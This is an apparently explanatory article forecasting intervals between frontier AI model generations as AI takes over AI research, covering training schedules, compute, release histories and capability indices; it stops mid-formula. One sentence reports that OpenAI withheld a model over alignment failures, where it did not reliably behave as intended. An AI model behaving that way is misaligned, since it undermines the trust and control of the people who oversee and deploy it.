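# How often new AI model generations could appear once AI does most AI research

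## How a frontier model is built and replaced

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build these models and keep replacing them with more capable ones. Forecasters call each replacement a new generation, though they do not all count generations the same way. The interval is the time from one generation to the next. For most of the field's history, people did all the work. AI systems now write code and run experiments for the companies that make them, and forecasters disagree about how the interval would change if AI systems did most of the research. Some expect it to keep shrinking, while others expect the months it takes to train a model to limit the pace.

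### From experiment to release

Work on a model begins with researchers testing changes, such as a different network architecture or a better mix of training data, on models far smaller than the one they mean to build. This works because performance tends to improve along regular curves as computation grows. OpenAI, for instance, predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from trial models that used less than a thousandth of its computation. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses this example to argue that small experiments can substitute for large ones. But small-scale results do not always carry over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a safety research project that AI agents carried out largely by themselves in April 2026, with excellent results at small scale that did not transfer cleanly to production-sized models.

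These trials produce a recipe that specifies the architecture, the training algorithm, the data, the size of the model and many other settings. Once the company commits to a recipe, it starts pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts text piece by piece, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. Engineers track the remaining error, called loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text, and as a good tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining the largest models takes months in big data centres. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage of text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

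Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score on a task. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. A company can post-train the same base model repeatedly, so one pretraining run may yield several products. In early 2025, Eth and Davidson still described post-training as far shorter than pretraining, though growing in length and importance. The two-stage picture is a simplification. The research institute Epoch AI considered sorting research tasks by training stage in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), its proposed inventory of everything AI researchers do, but decided against it, partly because real training processes are much more tangled.

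Chip failures and clashing software updates also interrupt long runs, and engineers have to find the fault, fix it and restart the run. Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and that its Claude model traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. The company would normally have expected this to take two to three days. Stoppages lengthen a run, so better maintenance can shorten it even if the recipe and the chips stay the same.

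After training, the company tests what the model can do and what harm it could help people do, for example in hacking or biology. Employees often use the model at this stage, before any customer does. A chart in *When AI builds itself* shows separate dates for when Anthropic's staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview and when it was released. Finally, the company releases the model to outside users through an app or a programming interface.

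Many of these steps can overlap with work on the next model. Researchers can look for a better recipe while the current model trains, and evaluators can test unfinished versions of a model. But pretraining can't start until the recipe is mostly settled, post-training needs a base model, and the final safety tests need the model that the company intends to release. Chips also limit overlap, because experiments and training runs use the same hardware, and two training runs can proceed at once only if the company has enough for both.

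### The interval between two overlapping models

An interval includes three periods that forecasts often treat as one: the time researchers spend improving the recipe, the run length (the calendar time training takes), and the release lag (the time from the end of training until outsiders can use the model). For example, a company might need six months to improve a recipe, four months to train, and two months to evaluate and release, and might begin research on model B as soon as it settles the recipe for model A.

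| Months | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Research on the recipe | Not begun |
| 7–10 | Training | Research on the recipe |
| 11–12 | Evaluation, then release | Research on the recipe |
| 13–16 | In public use | Training |
| 17–18 | In public use | Evaluation, then release |

Each model takes twelve months to make, yet the releases fall six months apart. The arithmetic behind this is short. A model's release date is the date its training starts, plus its run length, plus its release lag. Subtract A's date from B's and the result is:

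interval between releases = time between starts of training + change in run length + change in release lag

If run length and lag stay the same, the interval equals the time between starts of training. A long run therefore does not by itself lengthen the interval, but it does when the company has chips for only one run at a time, because B's training then cannot begin before A's ends. If the company hurried model B through evaluation in one month, customers would see an interval of five months even though the research and training had not changed.

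Actual schedules overlap like this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated Anthropic's internal research in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs had ended a month or two apart, in July, in August to September, and in September to October. All three were still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November, so a count of releases would have missed them. The end dates do not show how long each run took, or whether Anthropic pretrained each model from scratch or trained an existing base model further.

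In March 2025, the research organisation Forethought estimated in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* that a frontier training run took about three months and that frontier releases came one to two years apart, so training filled between an eighth and a quarter of the gap. For simplicity, Forethought treats research and retraining as happening one after the other, though it acknowledges that companies keep improving their software during a run.

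Once models do the research, overlapping generations limits how much each model can contribute to the next. In the schedule above, model A finishes training at the end of month 10, four months into the six months of research on model B, so it can help with only the last two. To get the full benefit of A as a researcher, a company must train A, use it to develop the next recipe, and only then train the successor. That loop takes ten months here (six of research and four of training), compared with a six-month interval when generations overlap. Release lag matters little, because employees can use A before customers do. So a short interval between releases is weak evidence that each generation is building the next.

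### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

How long a training run takes depends on how much calculation the recipe requires. The total, usually called "compute", is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A data centre that performs 10^25 FLOP a day completes a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance; better methods need less. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Effective compute is FLOP multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it can be used to compare a run on new algorithms with a run on old ones. If researchers at the data centre just described find algorithms four times as efficient, the company can use the gain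 in several ways.

| What the company does | Run length | FLOP used | Effective compute, in FLOP at the old efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old algorithms | 100 days | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Puts the whole gain into a stronger model | 100 days | 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 |
| Puts the whole gain into a shorter run | 25 days | 2.5 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Splits the gain | 50 days | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |

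A forecast of both much stronger models and much shorter training runs from the same efficiency gain has to divide that gain between them. In Eth and Davidson's illustration, a 30-fold gain cuts a two-month run to a third of its length and increases the model's effective compute tenfold.

For language models, Eth and Davidson start from an Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. They compare it with an informal finding that the cost of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months. The first figure leaves out gains from post-training, and the second includes the effects of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. They settle on a doubling time between the two, roughly six months, so a fourfold gain would take about a year at the pace of early 2025. This estimate is rough,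 and much later forecasting relies on similar ones.

Software progress covers every gain in capability that comes from better methods on fixed hardware, including gains that require no new training run. Examples of the latter are better prompts and scaffolding, the surrounding program that lets a model use a web browser or hand parts of a job to other copies of itself. Eth and Davidson report an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often raised performance in a particular domain more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. AI systems could therefore get noticeably better between generations.

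### What it means for AI to do most of the research

Epoch AI rates the automation of each research task on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 AI contributes nothing, and at level 1 it is an occasional convenience. At level 2 it assists, speeding up a person who drives the work and reviews everything. At level 3 it collaborates, doing large pieces under close direction. At level 4 it leads, completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Level 5 is autonomy, with little or no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a level 5 system as one that would identify a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person.

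Whether AI does "most" AI research depends on how much involvement counts. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of its AI research and development, so by a loose standard AI already does most of the research there. But AI led only 26% of the work, and the company found no area in which AI was fully autonomous. Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, which had invited METR in, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

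The distinction between leading and autonomy matters because the work people still do limits how fast research can go. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go at most ten times faster; if AI did half, it would go at most twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, when engineers could not review code as fast as Claude produced it. The company also reports that its engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that coding is only part of research, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. Kwa still calculates that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, though some of his METR colleagues reject the assumptions behind this estimate.

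After full automation, human researchers no longer limit the pace of AI research. Eth and Davidson define full automation as the point at which AI systems can replace any remote research worker at the leading companies. They estimate that in 2025 the compute used to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this could rise to millions within a few years. But they caution that the first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts. They roughly estimate that software efficiency might double every month or two after full automation, instead of every six months.

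Even a large increase in research labour may not speed up progress in proportion, since experiments still need chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It disputes an Anthropic estimate that doubling would take a speed-up about ten times what the company had observed, or roughly 40-fold. Because of this eightfold gap, the same observed productivity gain can lead to very different forecasts.

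Progress can speed up by more than the interval between models shrinks. If AI did the research on each recipe in the invented schedule ten times faster, six months would become about 18 days, with everything else unchanged. A company with chips for one run at a time could then start a run every four months, so its interval would fall from six months to four. The loop in which each model helps to build its successor would fall from ten months to a little under five. With enough chips for many parallel runs, the company could start a new model every 18 days, but most of those models would begin training before their predecessors had finished, so they could not have been built with their help. To get both the short interval and the feedback, the company would have to shorten the runs themselves, and for customers to notice, it would have to keep the release lag from growing. A forecast of the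 interval therefore has to estimate how much the recipe time, the run length and the release lag would each shrink if AI did most of the research.

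## What counts as a new generation, and the intervals so far

Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI released eight models with GPT-6 in their names. *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*, a report on the Turkish technology site Webtekno, treats the series as one generation. Counting every named model would give eight generations in eleven weeks. Forecasters also count generations differently, which explains part of their disagreement about future intervals.

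### Six ways to count

Under the strictest definition, only a new base model pretrained from scratch counts as a new generation. Forethought's analysis of retraining uses this definition because Forethought wants to know how long a company must wait before it can use better algorithms in a full training run. The definition is based on the most expensive step in making a model, but outsiders often can't tell when a company has pretrained a new one.

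News coverage mostly follows whole version numbers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" when it launched, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Companies choose these numbers themselves, and a new number doesn't have to reflect any particular amount of improvement.

A looser rule counts any named release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a narrower version that counts numbered mainline models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not minor variants. The exclusion matters because companies often sell several sizes under one number. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. In November it added GPT-6 Cyber, which CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes as a model for finding and exploiting security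 flaws. By default, Epoch AI counts a release only if it scores higher than every earlier model.

Growth models of AI progress don't represent individual AI systems, so forecasters who use them measure progress in effective compute. Eth and Davidson, for example, count doublings of software efficiency. Turning such a forecast into an interval between generations requires choosing how large an increase counts as a generation. Suppose a generation is a hundredfold increase in effective compute. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, puts the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Together, these rates make effective compute grow 30-fold a year, so a generation takes about 16 months. With Eth and Davidson's slower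 software estimate, a doubling every six months, it takes about 18 months.

Some forecasters use raw training compute instead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario of AI development, lists GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 and an invented successor, Agent-1, at 4 × 10^27. These increases are about 67-fold and 200-fold, so the size of a generation varies even within one list.

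A fifth rule counts a new generation each time a capability index, which combines many tests into one score, rises by a fixed amount. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reasons this way in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, where he estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's index in two months.

For the question of AI building AI, the most relevant date is when a company starts using a new model for its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues follow the models that their fictional company uses internally, and METR included unreleased models when it measured the pace of progress at Anthropic. Including these models can change the result. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times once recent internal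 models were added. But outsiders know least about the dates when companies start using models internally.

All six rules work badly for a model that its maker keeps updating. Mild cases already exist. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and the second made a large gain of 4.3 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score per model. GPT-5.1 got a new number but scored slightly below GPT-5. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 receives new weights every day. Such a model has no obvious successor, because its maker may never pretrain a new base, change the number or hold a launch, and staff always work with the current version. Someone counting generations could still record when its compute or index score passes some threshold, but if progress is smooth, the date depends on the threshold chosen. For these models it makes more sense to ask how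 long a gain of a given size takes.

### OpenAI from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The interval between whole-number versions fell from about 29 months to about 13. The smaller releases came much closer together. The table uses dates and scores that Epoch AI compiled in September 2026, with later entries from other sources.

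| Model | Release | Weeks since previous row | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 14 | 149.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 8 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 4 | 156.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 7 | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 11 | 161.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 8 | 166 |
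| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 11 | – |

From December 2025 to September 2026, successive releases came roughly 7 to 12 weeks apart, excluding GPT-5.3 Codex. Including it, the shortest gap is four weeks. One could reasonably call it a variant, since Codex is OpenAI's name for its coding products, but it also set a new record on the index when it came out. With or without it, the gaps vary but don't get steadily shorter.

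About half of the drop in the interval from 29 months to 13 came from faster progress, and the other half came from OpenAI moving to a new whole number after a smaller gain. The gain was about 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Gains per month rose by a factor of about 1.5 and the gain between generations shrank by about the same factor, which together account for the whole drop.

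The last part of that step was small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 166, four points above GPT-5.6 Sol. The apparent size of the change depends heavily on the test. AI Central's *Convergent Evolution* reports that Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Sol 80.5%. It also reports scores of 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broader measure.

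After Astra, version numbers became even less useful for counting generations. OpenAI's list of releases shows GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) calls GPT-6 a suite of models. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly. According to thezvi's *AI #188*, the company had to pull it over alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably behave as intended. The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian report, dates the next Astra to 17 November. The largest model went from 6 to 6.2 in eleven weeks, while the smaller Sol had three versions in eight weeks. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have shortened the interval between public versions of the largest model, and OpenAI may already have used it for some work internally.

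Google released its smaller models even faster. AI Central dates Gemini 3.6 Flash to 21 July, 3.7 to 13 August and 3.8 to 2 September, gaps of 23 and 20 days. If every numbered release counted as a generation, Google would have produced one about every three weeks, but these were updates to its cheaper line, and Google kept the price the same throughout.

### Anthropic's releases in 2026

Anthropic sells several lines of Claude models at once. Opus was the most powerful until Anthropic added Mythos and Fable. The next table compares each model with the previous one in its line. The dates and scores up to July come from Epoch AI, the date for Fable 5.1 from 9to5Mac, and the date for Opus 5.5 from Reuters.

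| Model | Release | Weeks since last model in its line | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 16 | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 10 | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 10 | 155.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 6 | 157.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | first in line | 162.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | 19 | 155.9 |
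| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 8 | 161.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 12 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 9 | joint highest in October |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 10 | 174 |

Within a model line, Anthropic's 2026 releases mostly came 6 to 12 weeks apart, close to OpenAI's pace. Its whole-number versions also came at a similar pace to OpenAI's. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, about 15 months after Claude 3 Opus, and Opus 5 followed 14 months later, in July 2026. The interval between Anthropic's whole-number versions therefore barely changed, even though its releases came much more often.

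The lines also overlap in strength. Opus 5 came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scored slightly lower, and Sonnet 5 scored lower than the month-old Opus 4.8. Putting all of Anthropic's releases in one sequence would give very short intervals, but many of the models would be weaker than the ones before them because they are cheaper models for other uses.

### Which releases have a new base model

Few releases can be classified with confidence. GPT-4 had its own pretraining run, and OpenAI presented GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a step in scaling up pretraining. But GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the index, five points below o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. o1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The larger pretraining run produced a new base model but not OpenAI's strongest model.

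DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes much more about its methods, made its reasoning model R1 by post-training the base of its earlier model V3. The index has V3 at 133.1 and R1, released 25 days later, at 139.7. R1 was not a new generation under the base-model rule, but its gain over V3 was more than a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The American companies disclose less. OpenAI's release list gives names, dates and a line about each product, which is not enough to work out which models share a base. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are "the same underlying model", but that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. That statement compares two products launched on the same day, so it doesn't show whether version 5.2 has the same base as 5.1.

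So outsiders look for clues, mainly in prices. Mythos Preview's price was about five times its predecessor's, which Todd takes as a sign that the model was about five times larger. A model that much larger would need a new base. AI Central reports that Astra launched at 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could have a similar explanation. Price cuts are much weaker evidence. Anthropic lowered the price of Fable 5.2 and made it up to 30% faster than 5.1, while OpenAI cut the price of GPT-6.2 Astra by 20%. A smaller new base could explain these changes, but so could the old base running on better software, or a company accepting thinner margins.

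The interval between new base models at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025 is therefore unknown. Their whole-number versions have come 13 to 14 months apart, which is within Forethought's range of one to two years between frontier releases, but a company can change the version number and the base model independently.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An index avoids this secrecy because anyone who can test a model can score it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page describes an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single scale. Companies rarely report results on the same benchmarks, so a simple average would not work. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models that took several of them, then gives each model the score that best explains its results.

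Epoch AI spells out this type of calculation for a companion index of mathematics tests:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Only the distance between two scores has meaning, so a score of 150 is not 15% better than 130.

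On this scale, progress sped up in 2024. In an early analysis, Epoch AI found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The September 2026 version instead fits separate trend lines, with gains of 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for reasoning models, which began with o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. On the day those two models came out, the reasoning line was nearly 5 points above the other, or about nine months of progress for the older kind of model. Part of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was thus a one-time gain from a new method.

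More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, since each release is another chance to set a record. Epoch AI checked for this by filling in the days between record-setting models with a straight line, and still found the acceleration. It also compared eight curves by fitting each to earlier data and testing its predictions on later data. Two straight lines, one for each type of model, did best overall. Several curves that bend upwards also did well on individual measures, so the data cannot show whether progress is now steady or still accelerating.

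In Epoch AI's table, 13 reasoning models set a new best score between September 2024 and June 2026, with a median gap of 52 days. Many of them beat a record held by the same company, so the lead passed from one company to another only five times in those 21 months, or roughly once every four months. Globaia counted 12 changes over a longer period, from March 2023 to November 2026, which is about the same rate.

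GPT-5 Pro set a record by beating GPT-5 by only 0.3 points, while o1 beat the previous record by 6. Defining a generation as a fixed gain in points treats such cases more fairly. The natural choice is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which people widely remember as a new generation and which was about 24 points. This table shows how long a 24-point gain takes at different rates.

| Rate, points a year | Where it comes from | Months for 24 points |
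|---|---|---|
| 6 | Models without reasoning, 2023 to early 2025 | 48 |
| 8 | All record-setting models before April 2024 | 36 |
| 10 | What happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5 | 29 |
| 14 | Reasoning models since September 2024 | 21 |
| 15 | All record-setting models since April 2024 | 19 |
| 29 | Anthropic's own index since October 2025 | 10 |

The last row is only an illustration. The figure of 29 comes from METR's measurement at Anthropic, which computes its own version of the index. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that the index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen about 29 a year since, with internal models included. Todd could not get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's. He guesses that Anthropic's has more coding tasks and more agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps by itself, while gains on Epoch AI's come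 more from advanced mathematics.

Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scales may not have the same unit. Todd was told that Anthropic had set the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than the original, to 130. Epoch AI's scale puts the newer one at 134.3, so if Anthropic also kept GPT-5 at 150, it would have stretched about 16 points into 20, making every rate on its index look about a quarter higher. Dividing a distance on one index by a rate on the other may therefore mix units. The ratio of Anthropic's two rates, about 1.9, is safer because stretching the scale affects both equally.

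The 24 points are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the step to GPT-5 could be anywhere from 20 to 29 points. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds benchmarks and refits the index. Fable 5.1 had 164 points in Lee's comparison and 166 in the October standings reported by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. On 4 November Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which starts from stated assumptions and updates them with the test results. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, argues that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that the results depend on how perfect scores are capped. Under the formula above, no finite ability guarantees a correct answer, so a perfect score pushes the estimate upwards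 without limit unless the score is capped. The choice of cap matters more as strong models get perfect scores on more tests.

Claude Fable 5.2 shows how much these details affect an interval. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at a record 174. The earlier trend for reasoning models, extended to early November, gives about 168, with a 90% range that ends at about 174. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5 and came out 15 months later. Measured against the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the next generation therefore took 15 months, compared with 29 for the last. But Globaia's chart, drawn from November data, has GPT-4 at 122, which makes that step 28 points, so Fable 5.2 covered only six-sevenths of a generation. Progress is faster on both readings, though one model above the trend could be an outlier or the start of a steeper climb.

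### Gains in tasks that are easy to check

A gain in index points may not reflect the same amount of progress in every kind of work. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined: its main index, its mathematics index, and METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. All three focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. This makes the tasks well suited to reinforcement learning, and companies have worked hard on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

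The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their training on such restricted conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration.

Ramez Naam takes the objection further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that machine-marked tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. He points to data from inside OpenAI, where the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. His data covers only a few months and includes little from Anthropic, where METR measured the strongest acceleration.

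In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a more direct test based on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet do its employees' jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a second test, published on 17 November, that included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the index. Neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. Models can improve a lot without meeting that standard, so the result is compatible with large gains since GPT-5. But a 24-point step every 15 months, or even every 10, could leave the top model unable to do the messier parts of a research job.

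## What sets the length of a training run

The length of a training run follows from its total FLOP and the speed of the company's chips:

run length = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose a run needs 10^27 FLOP and the company has 200,000 chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. At 35% utilisation, the run takes about 165 days. With a million of the same chips at the same utilisation, it would take about 33 days.

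The formula also helps to check published figures. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training speed. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and lasted 89 days, which implies about 30% utilisation. That is within the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu (2026) assume for pretraining in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. At 15%, the 165-day run would take 386 days, so raising utilisation from 15% to 35% shortens a run as much as using 2.3 times as many chips.

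The number of chips in a run is partly a choice, because companies use most of their research chips for other things. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. OpenAI could in principle have put all its research chips into one run and finished it several times faster, but its researchers would have had no chips for experiments in the meantime.

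Pretraining uses most of the FLOP in a training run but a smaller share of the time. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, gives the duration of each stage. Pretraining took about 23 days on up to 512 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI training. Training on long documents took another 20 hours, an intermediate stage called mid-training took 7 days, and post-training took about 10 days. Pretraining accounted for 97% of the FLOP but only 56% of the 41 days, because mid-training and post-training ran on 64 GPUs or fewer.

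### How long recent runs took

Epoch AI estimated the days and FLOP in this table. The last column divides the FLOP by the days to give the average speed of the cluster, the group of connected chips that did the training.

| Model | Published | Days | FLOP | Average FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^17 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^17 |
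| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^18 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^17 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^18 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^19 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | July 2025 | 133 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^17 |

Grok 3's training run used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4's but was five days shorter, so faster clusters supplied the entire increase. The six largest language models in the list all took between 89 and 104 days. The much longer runs came from developers with less hardware. Falcon-180B and EXAONE 4.0 trained at about the same average speed as GPT-3 did in 2020.

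The list ends in July 2025, and most of the lengths documented since then come from smaller developers. Arcee AI, an American company, could fund just over 30 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, so it designed its Trinity Large model to train within that time. The model uses only 4 of its 256 specialised sub-networks for each piece of text, which reduces the FLOP it needs. Pretraining took 33 days. Arcee's Atkins told VentureBeat that it would probably have taken two to three months on the previous generation of chips, and that "by that point, we're in a completely new generation".

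### The longest run worth doing

A company with few chips could train for years, but a rival could start later with better chips and algorithms and finish first. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turn this trade-off into a formula. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline T who wants to do as much calculation as possible. Waiting gets the developer better chips but leaves less time to use them. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a rate g, a run that starts at time S achieves:

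FLOP per dollar = H × e^(gS) × (T − S)

H is the computing power that a dollar buys at time zero. Differentiating with respect to S gives H × e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1], which equals zero when T − S = 1/g. The best run length is therefore 1/g. Delaying the start of an L-year run by one day makes the chips faster by a fraction g/365 but loses a fraction 1/(365L) of the training time, so the delay is worthwhile only if L is longer than 1/g.

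Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement. Better algorithms raise effective compute just as better chips do, so the two growth rates add. In a 2025 update, Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold:

best length = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 / (1.10 + 0.30) = 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

The interval around this figure is 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress ranges from twofold to sixfold a year. Epoch AI also found that training runs for 38 frontier language models had lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

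The trend toward longer runs depends heavily on the short runs of 2020 to 2022, and it seems to have stopped among the largest models. If run length grew 1.4-fold a year from Grok 3's 90 days, it would reach 8.6 months in spring 2028. If the largest runs stay at about three months, they will never reach the limit.

The original 2022 article used slower growth rates and also considered rising budgets. A developer who waits can often spend more, which is another reason to start late. These are the best lengths at the 2022 rates:

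| What improves over time | Best run length |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

Sevilla and colleagues added the last case in May 2026. A developer who can keep adding chips to a run has no reason to delay it while waiting for a bigger budget. But the algorithm stays as it was at the start, and as the cluster grows, more and more of the calculation uses that ageing algorithm. With h, b and s as the growth rates of chips, budgets and software, the best length L satisfies:

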